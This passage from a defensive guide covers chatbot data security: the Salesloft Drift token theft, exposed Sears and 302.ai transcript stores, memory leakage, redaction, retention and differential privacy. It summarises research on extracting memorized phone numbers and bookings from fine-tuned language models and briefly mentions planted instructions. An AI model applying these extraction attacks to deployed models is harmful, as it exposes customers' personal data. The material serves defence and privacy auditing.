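Larsen told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations." The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the theft affected them. Both figures can be correct, because some affected companies may not have announced it and some of the 700 may have lost nothing. Neither figure measures how many people's data the attackers took.

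Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and services company, published a detailed account of the data it lost. It had used Drift so that website visitors could contact it. The attackers entered its Salesforce system on August 12 and took some customer data from its support cases the next day. On August 17 they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. The stolen data included customers' email addresses, phone numbers and correspondence with support staff, but no attachments.

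The correspondence was especially valuable to the attackers because customers sometimes paste passwords and other secrets into support requests. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted to collect credentials like these, which could give them access to other systems. A support chatbot can reduce this risk by warning customers not to send passwords and by masking anything that looks like one before it reaches the CRM.

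Salesloft cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20 and asked customers to reconnect. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that this alert did not mention the token theft. Cloudflare learned of the theft on August 23 and told its customers on September 2, 16 days after the bulk export.

Salesloft also said at first that the incident affected only companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28 Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to open a very small number of email accounts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce system was untouched but one of its email accounts had been exposed. Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop, so a company that had checked only Salesforce could have missed a leak elsewhere.

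#### Limiting what a stolen token can do

A buyer can't prevent a break-in at its vendor, but it can limit what the vendor's access tokens permit. A chatbot that only collects visitors' messages needs permission to create new records in the CRM, but not to read existing support cases. If its token only permits creating records, someone who steals it can add false messages but can't copy old ones.

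The buyer can also restrict a token to certain network addresses. Salesloft publishes the addresses that genuine Drift requests come from, and the attackers used different ones. A rule that accepted only the published addresses would have blocked the requests Cloudflare recorded. It might not have stopped the attackers completely, because they had also been inside Drift's cloud account and may have been able to send requests from there.

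Cloudflare recommends watching for large exports and unfamiliar logins. The attackers' bulk export took three minutes, so an alarm that only notified staff would have been too slow, and the software should also pause large exports. In the days before the bulk export, the attackers explored Cloudflare's records and counted its support cases, which a chat product doesn't normally do. An alarm when they first entered could have given Cloudflare almost a day to react before they took any customer data, and more than four days before the bulk export.

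After the theft, Cloudflare began replacing the credentials for its connected software every week. Replacing a token makes a stolen copy of the old one useless, but a week may be too long to wait, since the attackers took their first data within a day of entering and finished within five days. Replacement also doesn't help if the vendor stores the new token where an intruder can still read it.

Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, 2025 and restored it on September 16. It replaced credentials, improved its logging, shortened internal sessions and reduced privileges. Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026) reports that Salesloft has since decided to phase out Drift and refer its customers to another vendor. A company that leaves any chat product should revoke the product's tokens in its CRM, because removing the chat window from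 the website does not revoke them.

### What to ask a vendor

A buyer should put these questions to the vendor before connecting a chatbot to any customer records.

| Question | Case behind it | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| What stops code in a reply from running on our staff's screens? | Lenovo | Sanitization wherever the conversation appears, and session cookies that code can't read |
| What does your server accept from the customer's browser? | Eurostar | Only the new message, or a full history whose every message the server checks |
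| Who reads security reports from outsiders, and how quickly? | Eurostar | A named team, a deadline and a backup contact |
| Can someone who takes over another chatbot reach ours? | Dialogflow CX | No, because each has its own environment and credentials |
| Could we tell afterwards if someone had altered our chatbot? | Dialogflow CX | Yes, from logs that an intruder can't change and we can read |
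| What does a visitor see when your server fails? | SRLabs | A short error message with no technical details |
| Which of our records can your tokens read, and can we cancel them ourselves? | Salesloft Drift | Only the records the chatbot needs, and yes, at any time |

The buyer should ask for evidence, such as a recent outside test that covered the staff screens and the connections to other software, because general assurances aren't enough. For example, Salesloft's security page lists yearly outside audits and security tests, but a customer can't tell from that list which of its records a token can read.

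Even a good answer from a vendor can become outdated when the vendor adds subcontractors. In the first half of 2026, Salesloft announced three new subcontractors to process data for its services, including Drift. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before adding a subcontractor, so the buyer can ask which data the new company will receive and refuse the connection if the answer is unsatisfactory.

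## Storing transcripts, recordings and customer memories

The shop, its chatbot vendor and the model provider may keep copies of Ana's chat about her kettle for months or years. Someone who finds those copies unprotected can read them without Ana's password, a stolen token or a clever message to the model.

Support logs often contain more personal data than the order database because customers can write whatever they like. An order form has boxes for details such as a name and address, but in a chat, a customer asking about a kettle might add that it is for her mother, who has just come out of hospital. The shop then has a copy of that information even though it has no use for it.

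Customers may also be less guarded with a chatbot than with a person. In a radio interview, The 21st Show's *The pitfalls of AI chatbots in customer service*, the marketing researcher Andy Jeon explained that people unconsciously expect a conversation with a machine to end there, with no human seeing it. They are often wrong, because companies keep conversations to check the quality of the answers, settle disputes and train staff or models. These purposes are reasonable, but none requires keeping every conversation in full for years.

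Phone systems collect even more, because a recording contains the customer's voice and anything else the microphone picks up.

### The Sears Home Services exposure

In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, Fowler (2026) describes three unencrypted databases that anyone with an internet connection could open without a password. The files dated from 2024 to 2026 and came from an AI assistant called Samantha, which booked repairs and answered customers by chat and phone. Every file in the limited sample Fowler examined referred to Sears Home Services.

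| Contents | Files | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Chat transcripts about scheduling | 2,116,011 | Not stated |
| Scheduling logs, as spreadsheets and recordings | 207,381 | 415.2 GB |
| Recordings of phone calls, with transcripts | 1,442,577 | 3.9 TB |
| Total | 3,765,969 | |

The total matches Fowler's count of about 3.7 million records, so that count already includes the recordings. It isn't the number of customers, because one phone call could produce both a recording and a transcript, while a single spreadsheet contained 54,359 complete chats.

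The files included names, home and email addresses, some phone numbers, and details of appliances and appointments. Fowler told The 21st Show that a criminal who calls claiming to be from Sears, and who already knows about the customer's broken dryer and the repair date, has a much better chance of getting a credit card number.

#### Recordings that ran on after the call

Some recordings lasted up to four hours. Fowler said in the interview that customers heard the assistant say goodbye, assumed the call was over and put the phone down without hanging up. The system kept recording conversations that had nothing to do with the repair. It also transcribed them, so anyone with access could search what people had said at home.

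A password on the database would have kept outsiders away from these recordings, but Sears would still have had them. The phone system should automatically end the call and stop recording right after the goodbye. A maximum call length is a useful backup, since booking a repair should never take four hours. Ending the call after a period of silence is less reliable, because people may be talking in the room.

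Unlike text, voice recordings could also be used to clone a customer's voice. Fowler cites research that criminals can do this with as little as 30 seconds of audio, and a customer can't change their voice as they would a leaked password. He presents cloning as a hypothetical risk and does not claim that anyone cloned a Sears customer's voice.

#### How Fowler found the files, and what remains unknown

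Some text transcripts linked to their source recordings, and these links revealed the additional databases. Fowler notified Transformco, the parent company of Sears Home Services. He wrote in his report that the files were closed to the public the next day, but said in the radio interview that it took only hours. Transformco replied that it had forwarded the notice to the person who managed the chatbot. Fowler heard nothing from that person, and nobody answered his second message.

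Fowler could not establish whether Sears or a contractor ran the databases, how long they had been open, or whether anyone else had copied the files. No theft was confirmed. He believes the exposure was short, because criminals also search for such databases to hold them to ransom. That is weak evidence, since a thief could copy the files without demanding a ransom. He wrote that only an internal investigation could show who else had accessed the databases.

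### The support chats at 302.ai

The support conversations in the 302.ai exposure were a small part of the archive. Tech Times UK puts the archive's size at 22.72 terabytes, nearly all of it images, video and audio. The chat logs, about 144,000 of them, made up less than 1% of the 17.6 million files, and the researchers did not say how many came from the sex-doll manufacturer's support chatbot.

The archive also held more than 26,000 ZIP files with conversation summaries, messages, replies and attachments. Some of these may have come from support chats, so even 144,000 is not a firm upper limit. Nobody has established that the archive contained all, or even most, of the manufacturer's support conversations.

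Some chat logs included dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves. The article reports this about the chat logs in general, not specifically about the support chats. But a support log from this manufacturer could embarrass a customer even if it contained only a name, because being a customer of such a company is itself sensitive.

The files were in a Microsoft cloud storage account belonging to 302.ai. The researchers thought the account was probably open by accident but could not be certain. The data went offline after they contacted the company. Here too, the data was exposed but no theft was confirmed, and the exposure does not show a breach at any of the providers whose models 302.ai offers.

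The manufacturer's customers had no way to prevent this, and had probably never heard of 302.ai. The manufacturer could at least have asked how long 302.ai kept conversations, and removed names and addresses before sending anything.

### Chatbots that remember customers

A transcript normally stays in storage until someone opens it. Some chatbots also have persistent memory, which saves notes about a customer and adds them to the context of later conversations so that the customer does not have to explain the same problem twice.

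Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated what such a memory reveals over time. They created 300 users, each with 24 personal attributes, such as age, occupation, income, disability and health insurance, taken from one respondent to a US census survey. A language model played each user in 80 conversations with a general-purpose assistant that helped with money, health, travel and other everyday matters. The study calls this assistant a support agent, but it was not a company's customer-service chatbot.

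The software summarized every conversation in every run, but the assistant could read earlier summaries while it talked in only half of the runs. At intervals, the researchers gave all the summaries to the model behind the assistant and asked it to infer the user's 24 attributes. They defined leakage as the share it inferred correctly, adjusted for overlapping attributes.

| Model | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory |
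|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

Letting the assistant use its memory raised leakage by five to eight percentage points. The figures without memory are at least as important for a company that stores conversations, because even when the assistant never looked at the summaries, someone who obtained them could have inferred about half of the attributes. Some of those inferences would have been right by luck, since always guessing the most common answer is often correct.

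#### How a guess becomes a record

The extra leakage came from ordinary, helpful conversation, without an attacker. Suppose Ana tells a shop's chatbot in March that she can't take morning deliveries because she works nights. In June, the chatbot offers her an afternoon slot so that she can sleep after her shift. She accepts and mentions that the hospital has changed her hours. The chatbot's notes now include where she works, which she would never have mentioned in reply to a routine question about a product.

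In the simulation, 38% of replies by assistants with memory repeated or assumed something from an earlier conversation. Users mostly confirmed it or let it pass. Removing such remarks about an attribute for ten conversations reduced later disclosures of that attribute. The reduction was about twice as large as predicted from the remarks' effect on the user's next message, so each remark also made later remarks more likely.

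Refusing to answer didn't stop the model from inferring whether users had health insurance. When simulated users were instructed not to reveal their attributes, those without insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had it. After a refusal, the model identified uninsured users more often, but it also misclassified more of the insured ones, whose records became less accurate because they had tried to keep their insurance status private.

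Real customers may behave differently, but a small pilot found a similar pattern. Eight people each had 30 conversations with an assistant, half of them with its memory on. The researchers asked them not to state eight personal attributes directly. For every person, the model first inferred more of these attributes with memory on than with it off. For seven of the eight participants, it correctly inferred at least one attribute that they didn't remember mentioning.

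The gap in leakage between chatbots with and without memory grew over many conversations, and one model leaked less with memory for about the first half of the run. Ana may contact the shop three times a year, so the study gives little reason to expect that reading old notes would expose her more. A bank, clinic or phone company that talks to the same customers every week has more reason to worry.

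#### Which remedy kept the benefit

Kaneko and colleagues tested remedies on two of the models. Another model rated the replies from one to five on helpfulness and on how well they carried on from earlier conversations.

| Set-up | Leakage | Helpfulness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Removing personal clues from users' messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
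| Removing personal clues from the notes before saving them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Telling the assistant not to mention personal attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The last remedy was a short instruction telling the assistant not to state, assume or ask to confirm a personal attribute unless the user brought it up. It reduced the share of replies that mentioned an attribute from 54% to 12% and kept most of the benefit. The assistant could still use the user's earlier requests and preferences.

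The tests on system prompts and retrieval databases showed that an instruction is a poor defence against an attacker. It can work here because nobody is trying to defeat it, and it only has to change how the assistant usually behaves. But leakage was still 53%, and an instruction doesn't protect stolen notes. A company more worried about theft than continuity might reasonably clean the notes instead.

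Giving the assistant less of its memory also helped. In another test, software selected only the five summaries most relevant to each message, and the gap between results with and without memory shrank from 11 points to six with one model and from eight to three with the other.

A shop can replace free-text notes with a few fixed fields, such as preferred language, delivery instructions and open complaints. There would then be no field for a note about Ana's employer. The chatbot would seem less attentive, but that probably matters little for a simple purchase such as a kettle.

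### Collecting less

Data that a company never collects can't leak, so this is the first safeguard to consider. It is also usually the cheapest.

Ana's shop can also record fewer calls. If it reviews 2% of its phone calls for quality, it could record only that 2%. When it needs a recording only to make a transcript, it could delete the recording as soon as the transcript is done. For most queries about late parcels, the shop doesn't need to keep the transcript for long either, because a line in the ticket with the order number, the problem and the answer is enough.

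A company can't always tell in advance which conversations it will need. A customer may complain weeks later that the chatbot promised a refund, and without the transcript neither side can prove what the chatbot wrote. That is a good reason to keep transcripts for a limited time, but not to keep hours of audio from a customer's living room.

### Redaction

Redaction means removing or masking personal data in text before the company uses or stores it. A company can redact text before sending it to the model, before saving the transcript, or both. The first protects against exposure at the model provider. The second protects the company's own logs, but only if no other system has already saved the original.

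#### Masking before the text reaches the model

Salesforce's *Explore LLM Data Masking* describes how the Einstein Trust Layer, the software between Salesforce's products and the language models, masks sensitive data. The layer looks for this data using pattern matching and machine learning. If it finds the name Jim, it replaces the name with a placeholder that stands for the first person named in the text, so the model never receives the real name.

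Salesforce offers two kinds of masking. Pattern-based masking looks for text with a recognisable form, such as the number of digits in a US social security number. Field-based masking masks values according to the database field they come from, so it is useful for records but not for what a customer types freely.

However, Salesforce's masking is "currently disabled for agents," the products that most resemble a support agent, according to *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer* as it stood in May 2026. Masking remains available for features built into other products, such as suggested replies for support staff and summaries of their work. A company could therefore have masking on when an employee drafts an answer to Ana and off when an agent answers her directly.

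Salesforce explains that masking often hides details agents need to do their jobs. An agent that sees only placeholders can't notice that a customer has misspelled her street, and it may confuse two people with the same surname. But the model can do many tasks without the real values. For example, it can ask a tool to send a parcel to "address 1," and ordinary code can fill in the address after the model has finished.

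According to Salesforce's documentation, whether the company's Trust Layer removes personal data before sending text to outside models depends on the feature. The documentation is a better guide than general descriptions, which can easily mislead buyers. For example, Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, an article about the company's security for AI agents, describes the Trust Layer as removing this data. Buyers should check the current setting for each feature they plan to use.

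Where masking is available, developers still have to set it up correctly. Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API* tells them to check that masking is on and supports their language and region, and to specify the right region in each request. It also says that the feature masks only "selected" kinds of personal and payment data. The Sears files were in English and Spanish, so a company with similar customers would have to test masking in both languages.

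#### What redaction misses

No detector finds everything, and a small error rate can leave a lot of data behind. Suppose a company stores one million transcripts, each with two identifiers, such as a name and a phone number, and its software detects 98% of them:

1,000,000 × 2 × (1 − 0.98) = 40,000

The software removes 1,960,000 of the two million identifiers and leaves 40,000. If the misses are independent of each other, about 39,600 transcripts still contain at least one identifier. Redaction greatly reduces the exposure, but the company can't treat the redacted file as anonymous.

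The misses are unlikely to be random. Software may overlook an unusual name, a phone number written in words, or an address that speech recognition has garbled. Some groups of customers will then get less protection than the 98% average.

Removing names from transcripts still leaves clues. A transcript about a night nurse with a broken oven in a small village may identify her without her name. In the memory study, cleaning the notes before saving them reduced leakage only from 58% to 51%, even though the cleaning targeted the same 24 attributes that the researchers then tried to infer.

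Redacting a transcript is not enough if the company keeps the original recording. At Sears, transcripts linked to the audio, in which customers spoke their names. A company also has to redact the recording, delete it, or at least store it where someone who gets the transcripts can't open it.

### Encryption

Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. It would have made the Sears files useless to a stranger who copied them without the key. Fowler writes that he moves on when he finds encrypted files, because he can't read them.

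The phrase "encrypted storage" can be misleading. Many cloud services encrypt their disks automatically, which protects the data if a disk is stolen. But the service decrypts a file whenever someone with permission requests it, and if the storage is mistakenly set to public, everyone has permission.

For stronger protection, the company can encrypt each transcript before saving it and keep the key in a separate system. Anyone who then finds the storage open gets only unreadable files. However, staff can no longer search the transcripts directly, and the records can't be recovered if the key is lost. Encryption also doesn't help when an intruder uses software that is allowed to decrypt the data. The thieves who held Drift's tokens got readable support cases because Salesforce treated their requests as genuine.

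### Access to stored conversations

Companies should block public access to storage across the whole cloud account, so that one employee can't accidentally open a folder to the internet. The 2024 exposure at the chatbot builder WotNot shows how this happens. According to eWeek, WotNot told Cybernews that it had changed its storage access rules "to accommodate a specific use case" and had not checked the result thoroughly. Customers on its free plan reportedly used that storage.

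The files WotNot left open included passports and medical records. According to SC Media's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot's misconfigured cloud database*, researchers discovered them in late August, but the company did not secure them until November. A daily automatic test that tries to open the storage from outside without a login would have caught the mistake within a day. It should also run after every software update or move to a new system, since Fowler named both as common causes of such exposures.

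Few people inside the company need the whole archive. A quality reviewer needs a sample, and a support worker needs the past conversations of the customer they are helping. An engineer investigating a fault can usually work with redacted copies. Fowler recommends granting access explicitly, according to need, and checking it continuously.

The company should also record who opens which files, and keep that record somewhere an intruder can't change it. If Sears or its contractor had such a record, it could have determined who had opened the files, which Fowler could not. Without one, a company may have to assume that an intruder opened every file and warn everyone whose data was in them.

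### Deletion on a schedule

Old conversations rarely help customers but remain as useful to a thief as new ones. A retention schedule sets a deletion date for each kind of data when the company saves it, so nobody has to remember to delete it.

Deleting transcripts sooner also compensates for imperfect redaction. A company that receives one million transcripts a year and keeps each for three months holds about 250,000 at any time. With the same two identifiers per transcript and 98% detection, the archive contains about 10,000 missed identifiers instead of 40,000. To reach 10,000 while keeping transcripts for a full year, the company would have to raise detection to 99.5%, which is probably much harder than deleting files.

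Ana's shop might use a schedule like the one below. The periods are only examples, and the law may require others.

| Data | Why the shop keeps it | When the shop deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Quality checks on a sample | After 30 days |
| Full transcripts | Complaints about what the chatbot promised | After 90 days |
| Short summary in the ticket | Returns and repairs | When the guarantee ends |
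| Memory notes | Convenience in later chats | After a year without contact, or when the customer asks |
| Log of tool calls, without message text or addresses | Tracing past misuse | After two years |

The last row settles a conflict between privacy and security. A company that discovers a planted instruction needs old logs to find out whether the agent followed it, possibly long before anyone reported the flaw. A record that the agent opened account 5512 and sent an email at 3:14 is usually enough to start with, without Ana's messages. This record is still personal data and needs protection, because the shop can connect the account number to Ana.

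Deleting the shop's own copy doesn't remove the others. Ana's chat created five copies at three organisations, and each may have its own deletion date. The search index may hold an embedding of her ticket, and backups may hold everything. The contract should specify when the vendor deletes its copies and how it confirms the deletion.

Salesforce lists "zero data retention" among the features of its Trust Layer. The term normally means that the model provider keeps no copy after sending its reply. It doesn't cover the customer database or the chatbot vendor's logs. The same Salesforce page advertises an audit trail that tracks each prompt through every step. Such a trail helps investigate faults, but if it contains the text of the prompt, it is another copy of the conversation that needs a deletion date.

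## Training a model on support conversations

Deleting a support transcript doesn't remove it from a model fine-tuned on it, because some of its content may survive in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Nobody can search the weights for a customer's phone number and erase it. The company also can't restrict the phone number to that customer's own chats, because the same weights generate the replies to every customer.

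### Why companies fine-tune

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a narrow job. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on about 10,000 examples, mostly from Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank. The model then sorted between 91% and 94% of new questions into the right category, up from 56%. That improvement would be very useful to a bank that routes thousands of messages a day.

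Privacy can also lead a company to train a model on support conversations. Hong, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) that companies with sensitive customer data often can't send it to an outside provider, so they want a small model on their own computers. Small models need extra training for customer service, and old conversations can provide it. The company then keeps its transcripts from the provider, but it uses them to train a model that strangers can question.

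### How a model memorizes a phone number

Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the real next token. Thousands of conversations continue "your parcel should arrive on" in a few similar ways, so the model learns a general pattern. No such pattern predicts the digits of Ana's phone number, so the model can get better at predicting them only by linking those particular digits to the words around them.

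Each adjustment is usually small, but they add up when the number appears repeatedly. Developers also tend to train on the whole dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that models memorized ID numbers over 20 epochs even with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less computing power and trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones.

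A support chatbot can train on a customer's details many times even if the customer typed them only once. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes bots that handle bookings. Their developers split each conversation into turns and train the bot to list, at every turn, everything the customer has specified so far. In a ten-turn chat, a phone number from the first turn therefore appears in ten training examples, and the model trains on it 30 times over three epochs.

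### How researchers measure memorization

A model that outputs a real phone number may have memorized it, copied it from the conversation or guessed it. To tell these apart, researchers add invented secrets, called canaries, to the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced this method in 2019, and two years later they recovered real training text, including personal information, from the early model GPT-2.

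Researchers can ask the trained model to complete the text around a canary and count how many secrets come out. This extraction rate is easy to understand, but it misses secrets that the model has almost memorized. A more sensitive measure, called exposure, compares the real secret with all the alternatives:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the real one)

If the secret is a four-digit code, the researchers rank all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model assigns to each. If the real code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is 6.6. A random ranking would put it around 5,000th on average, with an exposure of about 1. A code can rank first without appearing in the model's reply, so high exposure is a warning but doesn't prove that anyone could extract the code.

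The result also depends on where the researchers put the canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues put each code in the bank data eight times. With adjustments of constant size, median exposure was 3.7 when all eight came early in training and 13.3 when they came late. When the adjustments shrank towards the end of training, as they often do in practice, the pattern reversed, to 8.8 for early codes and 1.3 for late ones. A company that plants a few canaries in one place may therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the rest of its data.

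Researchers sometimes use a third test, membership inference, which estimates whether a record was in the training data. It is a poor substitute for trying to extract the secrets. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that one recent method was little better than chance at predicting which secrets the model would reveal.

### What the experiments recovered

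In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number the researchers would try to recover. They assumed an attacker who could query the model and knew the text just before the number. The model based on Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data and 73.6% of those that appeared five times. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the rates were 44.8% and 94.4%. The emails have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the numbers before the experiment, which would inflate these rates.

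Noor and colleagues gave the attacker the same knowledge but planted each email address and phone number between one and 50 times, and trained for three epochs. Their Llama-3.2-1B revealed 16% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma-3-1B, a Google model of similar size, revealed almost none of the secrets that appeared ten times or fewer, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times.

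The two studies started from the same Llama model and got 74% and 16% for five appearances. They used different data and training settings, so a particular company can't predict its own result from either figure. In both studies, repetition raised the risk steeply, and a company can't assume there is a safe number of appearances.

How often a name is repeated may predict its extraction less well in real records than in planted ones. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often their attack extracted it. Given the preceding text and a name's first letter, Llama-3.2-1B completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after. But both totals covered only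 15 different names, and at least some of the correct completions were probably guesses at common names, since the original model had never trained on these records.

#### The test closest to customer support

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MultiWOZ, a research collection of 8,438 staged conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services. They assumed the attacker could see the probability of each possible next word, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. They generated thousands of candidate bookings and kept the 100 that looked most like training data.

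Up to 42% of those bookings matched the training data when the attacker had no other information, and the best result was over 70% when the attacker already knew part of a booking. These percentages are the share of the attacker's final guesses that were right, not the share of the training records recovered. A guess also counted as right if it matched only part of a real booking, such as a Friday train for two people, which someone could guess by luck. The study is good evidence that such bots memorize bookings, but it doesn't show that an attacker could find out where a particular customer is travelling.

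#### Copying is safer than recalling

Schwarzschild and colleagues also added invented customers to the bank data, each with a four-digit reference code that the model had to include in its reply. In some runs, the customer's message also contained the code, and the model learned to copy it from there. When the researchers later hid the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 appearances. In other runs, they masked the code in the message but left it in the reply, so the model could only produce it by memorizing it. Median exposure then reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

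If Ana's shop masks phone numbers in customers' messages but not in the replies, it creates the conditions that produced the most memorization. The same may happen when a support worker looks up Ana's address in the CRM and types it into the chat, because the address doesn't appear earlier in the transcript. The shop should therefore mask both sides of the conversation.

### Has a deployed chatbot leaked its training data?

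Open storage or stolen tokens exposed the customer data in the Sears, 302.ai and Salesloft Drift cases. None of those cases involved a support chatbot reproducing conversations from its fine-tuning data. The researchers ran the experiments above on models they trained themselves, and the results don't establish that any company's customers have been harmed this way.

Such leaks may well be rare. The attacker usually needs the text that came before the secret and some way to check the answer, and an unprotected database is a much easier target. Companies also seldom give website visitors direct access to the model. The chat application adds a system prompt and other text around whatever the customer types, which may make it harder to get the model to continue an old transcript.

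However, such a leak would be hard to notice. If the shop's chatbot gave Tom a stranger's phone number, he would probably assume the number was wrong or made up. The shop's logs would show a normal conversation, with no unauthorised login or unusual lookup. So although there is little evidence of harm, the lack of known victims is not good evidence that the chatbot is safe.

One plausible attacker would already have a redacted copy of the transcripts. That copy contains the text before each missing value, which the attacks require. If the company trained its model on the unredacted originals, the model might reproduce some of the missing values. A company that redacts its archive should therefore train only on the redacted version.

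### Comparing the remedies

#### Redacting first

Redaction before training keeps known identifiers out of the model, except those the software misses, but it doesn't remove other sensitive facts. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) planted a secret, an invented medicine, in an artificial patient's record. A filter removed names, addresses and phone numbers but left the medicine, and models trained on the filtered records generally leaked it about as much as models trained on the full records. The test provides little evidence about how well redaction protects a phone number, but it suggests that a support transcript about a customer's debt or illness remains risky after the name is removed.

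#### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated transcripts takes little work and usually doesn't harm quality. But Ana's phone number may appear in six otherwise different conversations, and software that looks for identical texts will keep all six. Searching for repeated identifiers, or limiting how many conversations each customer contributes, would be better. Zhang and colleagues also propose training on each conversation as a whole, so that a detail from the first turn doesn't reappear at every later turn. This takes more memory and data. Even then, Al Sahili and colleagues recovered at least a third of the numbers that appeared only once.

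#### Training on synthetic conversations

Hong and colleagues turned more than 30,000 conversations from four Chinese banks into 12 flowcharts of how the service works. GPT-4 then wrote 1,800 synthetic conversations from the flowcharts, which the researchers used to train a small model. In a three-month trial, each system contacted customers 125 times about repaying debts, and the new system scored higher than three commercial products.

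The researchers tested for memorization on MultiWOZ instead of the bank data. A model trained on real conversations often reproduced customers' preferences, while one trained on synthetic conversations did so about as often as GPT-3.5 without this training. The comparison is only approximate because GPT-3.5 is a different model. The method still makes sense, because a flowchart needs a step for checking an address but doesn't need any particular customer's address. Someone should read the flowcharts before they leave the company, since a model wrote them from real conversations and may have included a customer's details.

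Rewriting the real records one at a time is riskier. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a plain paraphrase kept the patient's name, address and invented medicine. Telling the rewriting model to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones worked much better and gave the study's best overall balance of privacy and quality. When a strong model did the rewriting, leakage remained low even for records that appeared 64 times. But the rewriting model may miss some details, and if an outside provider runs it, the company has to send that provider every original record.

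#### Using retrieval instead

Many companies fine-tune a model to teach it facts that it could look up. A delivery policy belongs in the help pages, and a customer's order belongs in the CRM. With retrieval, software can check who is asking before it fetches a record, and deleting the record removes it from future answers, neither of which is possible with a fact in the model's weights. Retrieval can still leak data in other ways.

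Retrieval is less useful for skills such as sorting messages into the right category, where fine-tuning greatly improved the bank model, but those skills rarely require personal details such as phone numbers. Ana's shop could keep customer facts in the CRM and, if it needs fine-tuning, train on invented conversations about late kettle deliveries.

#### Repairing the model afterwards

Developers can also train a finished model to forget particular data or to leave personal data out of its answers. Szep and colleagues found that these methods generally balanced privacy and quality more consistently than the preventive methods they tested. The results depended heavily on the examples of personal data the developers supplied. If the shop no longer knows which details the model has memorized, retraining without the unwanted conversations is safer, though it costs more.

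### Differential privacy

The remedies above reduce the risk without setting a limit on it. Differential privacy sets one. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small amount δ:

probability with Ana's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

The limit also holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here, e is about 2.718, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without Ana's data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her phone number, and δ is 0.00001, a common choice.

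| ε | e^ε | Highest chance if the model trains on Ana's data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2.7 | About 13 in a million |
| 5 | About 148 | About 158 in a million |
| 8 | About 2,981 | About 2,991 in a million, or 1 in 334 |

The guarantee in the last row is weak. If the chance without Ana's data were one in a thousand, the formula for ε = 8 would give a limit above 100%, which doesn't restrict the chance at all.

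In practice, developers usually use a method called DP-SGD. For each training example, the software calculates how the example would change the weights and shrinks that change if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds random noise to the combined changes, so that no single example has a clear effect. Noor and colleagues found that limiting the size of the changes without adding noise delayed extraction in some models, but in Gemma-3-1B it raised the extraction rate for secrets that appeared 50 times from 62% to 83%. With noise added and ε set to 5, none of their 9,600 attempts across four models recovered a secret.

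#### One person or one conversation

Companies most easily get the "one person's data" part of the definition wrong. DP-SGD normally protects each training example individually. If Ana has ten conversations with the shop and each counts as one example with ε = 1, the guarantee for all ten together is only ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. To protect Ana properly, the shop has to treat all her conversations as a single unit, which limits how much the model can learn from frequent customers.

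The guarantee also weakens with each new model. Lahjouji and Colaco note that privacy losses combine across releases, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes regular retraining on new data as common practice. If twelve monthly models are each trained on Ana's data at ε = 1, simple addition gives a total ε of 12.

For the same reason, the zero in Noor and colleagues' test is a good experimental result but not a guarantee. A secret that appeared in 50 separate examples had almost no formal protection at ε = 5. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found exposure close to chance in Pythia 1B at both ε = 8 and ε = 0.1. Today's attacks may be too weak to reveal the difference between a strong guarantee and a poor one.

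#### The cost in quality

Noor and colleagues also tested how well the trained models did two ordinary tasks. The models sorted news articles by topic and judged whether one sentence follows from another, choosing from three possible answers for the second task.

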